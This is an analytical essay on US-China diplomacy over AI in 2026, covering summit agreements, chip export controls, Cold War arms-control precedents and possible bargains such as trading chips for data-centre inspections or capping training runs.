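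The next agreement on AI came at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where the presidents decided that their governments would hold a dialogue on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed despite several grievances listed in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), including a White House memo that had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. American officials at first confirmed the dialogue only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would deal with keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that between competitors "it is a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails'". Xi warned of conflict over Taiwan at the summit, but the White House's summary did not mention the island,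 as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* notes.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to Anthropic's Mythos model, not to a change in chip policy. Anthropic's programme for repairing software with Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June, less than a month after Beijing confirmed the dialogue, Washington restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, though it later lifted the restriction on Fable. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the talks wouldn't get them help with the problem that had prompted the dialogue.

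Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI, which he calls "super intelligence", "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both governments nevertheless announced that the summit had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives Beijing's account, in which China "respects" the American choice of words. As described, neither measure limits any AI system or depends on chips or Taiwan. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).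 That work could be more useful than either AI measure in a confrontation over Taiwan.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States released its rule on rented chips. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's account is weaker evidence of an agreement than the September announcements, which both governments made. The same day, he also said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that the joint declaration Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen covers strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United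 Nations.

Xi also raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, but the reports don't connect it to AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour-long meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the next exchange under the September dialogue. If it was, the dialogue is still far from the regular work between specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The leaders could still define "minimum" at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

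The leaders reported some agreement on AI at all three meetings, although Washington had tightened its chip controls shortly before the San Francisco and Shenzhen meetings and loosened them a few months before the one in Beijing. Neither leverage nor mistrust explains this record, since the talks neither achieved more when the controls were tight nor failed after each tightening. But the leaders agreed only to talk, to warn each other or to affirm a policy they already held. These steps are too small to show whether the controls would stop Beijing from admitting inspectors or Washington from accepting a cap.

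### Arms control during the Cold War embargo

The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of goods, including computers and precision machine tools, that none of them would sell without the others' consent. While these controls were in force, Washington and Moscow signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), the first SALT agreement (1972), a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles (1987) and the START treaty (1991).

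In the spring of 1987, Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold Moscow equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. It was the worst scandal in the history of CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Evidently a country can agree with a rival to limit its most dangerous weapons even when that rival won't sell it computers. This doesn't show that the embargo helped, because Moscow may have signed in spite of it.

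Congress tried to use trade as leverage in December 1974, when it voted to make normal trade terms depend on the Soviet Union letting its citizens emigrate. Moscow rejected the whole trade agreement a few weeks later, and Jewish emigration, which was already falling, fell further. The arms talks, which had no such condition, led to a second SALT agreement in 1979.

Export controls and arms control were easier to keep apart during the Cold War, because the embargo covered computers while the treaties covered missiles and nuclear tests. An AI agreement would probably limit chips or what they compute, and Washington already withholds chips from China. Beijing could hardly discuss how many chips it may use without asking why it can't buy them. China also bought American chips freely for decades before the controls, whereas the Soviet Union never had such access.

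alesziegler suggests that nuclear treaties became possible only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. That fits the limits on numbers of missiles, which began in 1972, when Moscow had drawn level in launchers. It doesn't fit the test ban of 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. The test ban stopped a dangerous activity and left both arsenals as they were. China might likewise accept a common rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons while it is behind, but refuse a ceiling that would keep it there.

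### Three possible bargains

The most modest bargain would keep chips out of safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts from the two countries to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. They adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the countries act in "parallel", with neither making its safeguards depend on the other's. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, also wants chips left out of the talks, but he hopes the talks will lead to some constraints on both countries' AI.

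Beijing could refuse because it would be cooperating on safety while getting no concessions on chips, the issue it raised in Geneva. Washington might worry that explaining how it tests for a dangerous ability would help China develop that ability. Parallel action works for safeguards that each government wants whatever its rival does, such as human control of nuclear weapons, but it can't slow a race that is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by rushing.

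Washington could instead exchange chips for verification. China would declare its data centres and admit inspectors, and Washington would license a fixed number of chips for the inspected sites. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chip access for Chinese restraint. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI, in which case Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get them lifted. Beijing has also left the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests it won't concede much for more of them. It might concede more for newer chips or lithography machines, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

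The American objection to trading chips for inspections is that China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the loss. If Washington licensed 600,000 chips in 12 equal monthly shipments and China ended inspections after the third, it would keep 150,000. Renting China the use of chips located in other countries would be safer still. Beijing has a similar objection, that Washington might stop the supply over an unrelated dispute, as it did with the H20, and China couldn't take back what the inspectors had learned.

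Reciprocal limits would restrict AI development in both countries, but each government would have reason to reject terms that favor the other. By the rough estimates used earlier, the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2.8 million. If each switched off half, the United States would still have five times as many as China, and Beijing would have agreed to stay behind. If both accepted a ceiling of 5 million, the United States would have to switch off 9 million while China could add 2.2 million, which no president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" would accept.

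A cap on the size of single training runs looks more promising. Both countries could train equally large models, and the United States would keep its larger industry for serving AI models to customers. American companies would still lose much of their lead in the best models, and China would still have to admit inspectors. But the chip controls now have no condition for relaxing them, and Washington could add one by promising to relax them in steps as the inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the cap.

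A president can make this offer only while the executive branch decides which chips China may buy. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Trump or his successor would probably need Congress's consent to offer China Blackwell chips.
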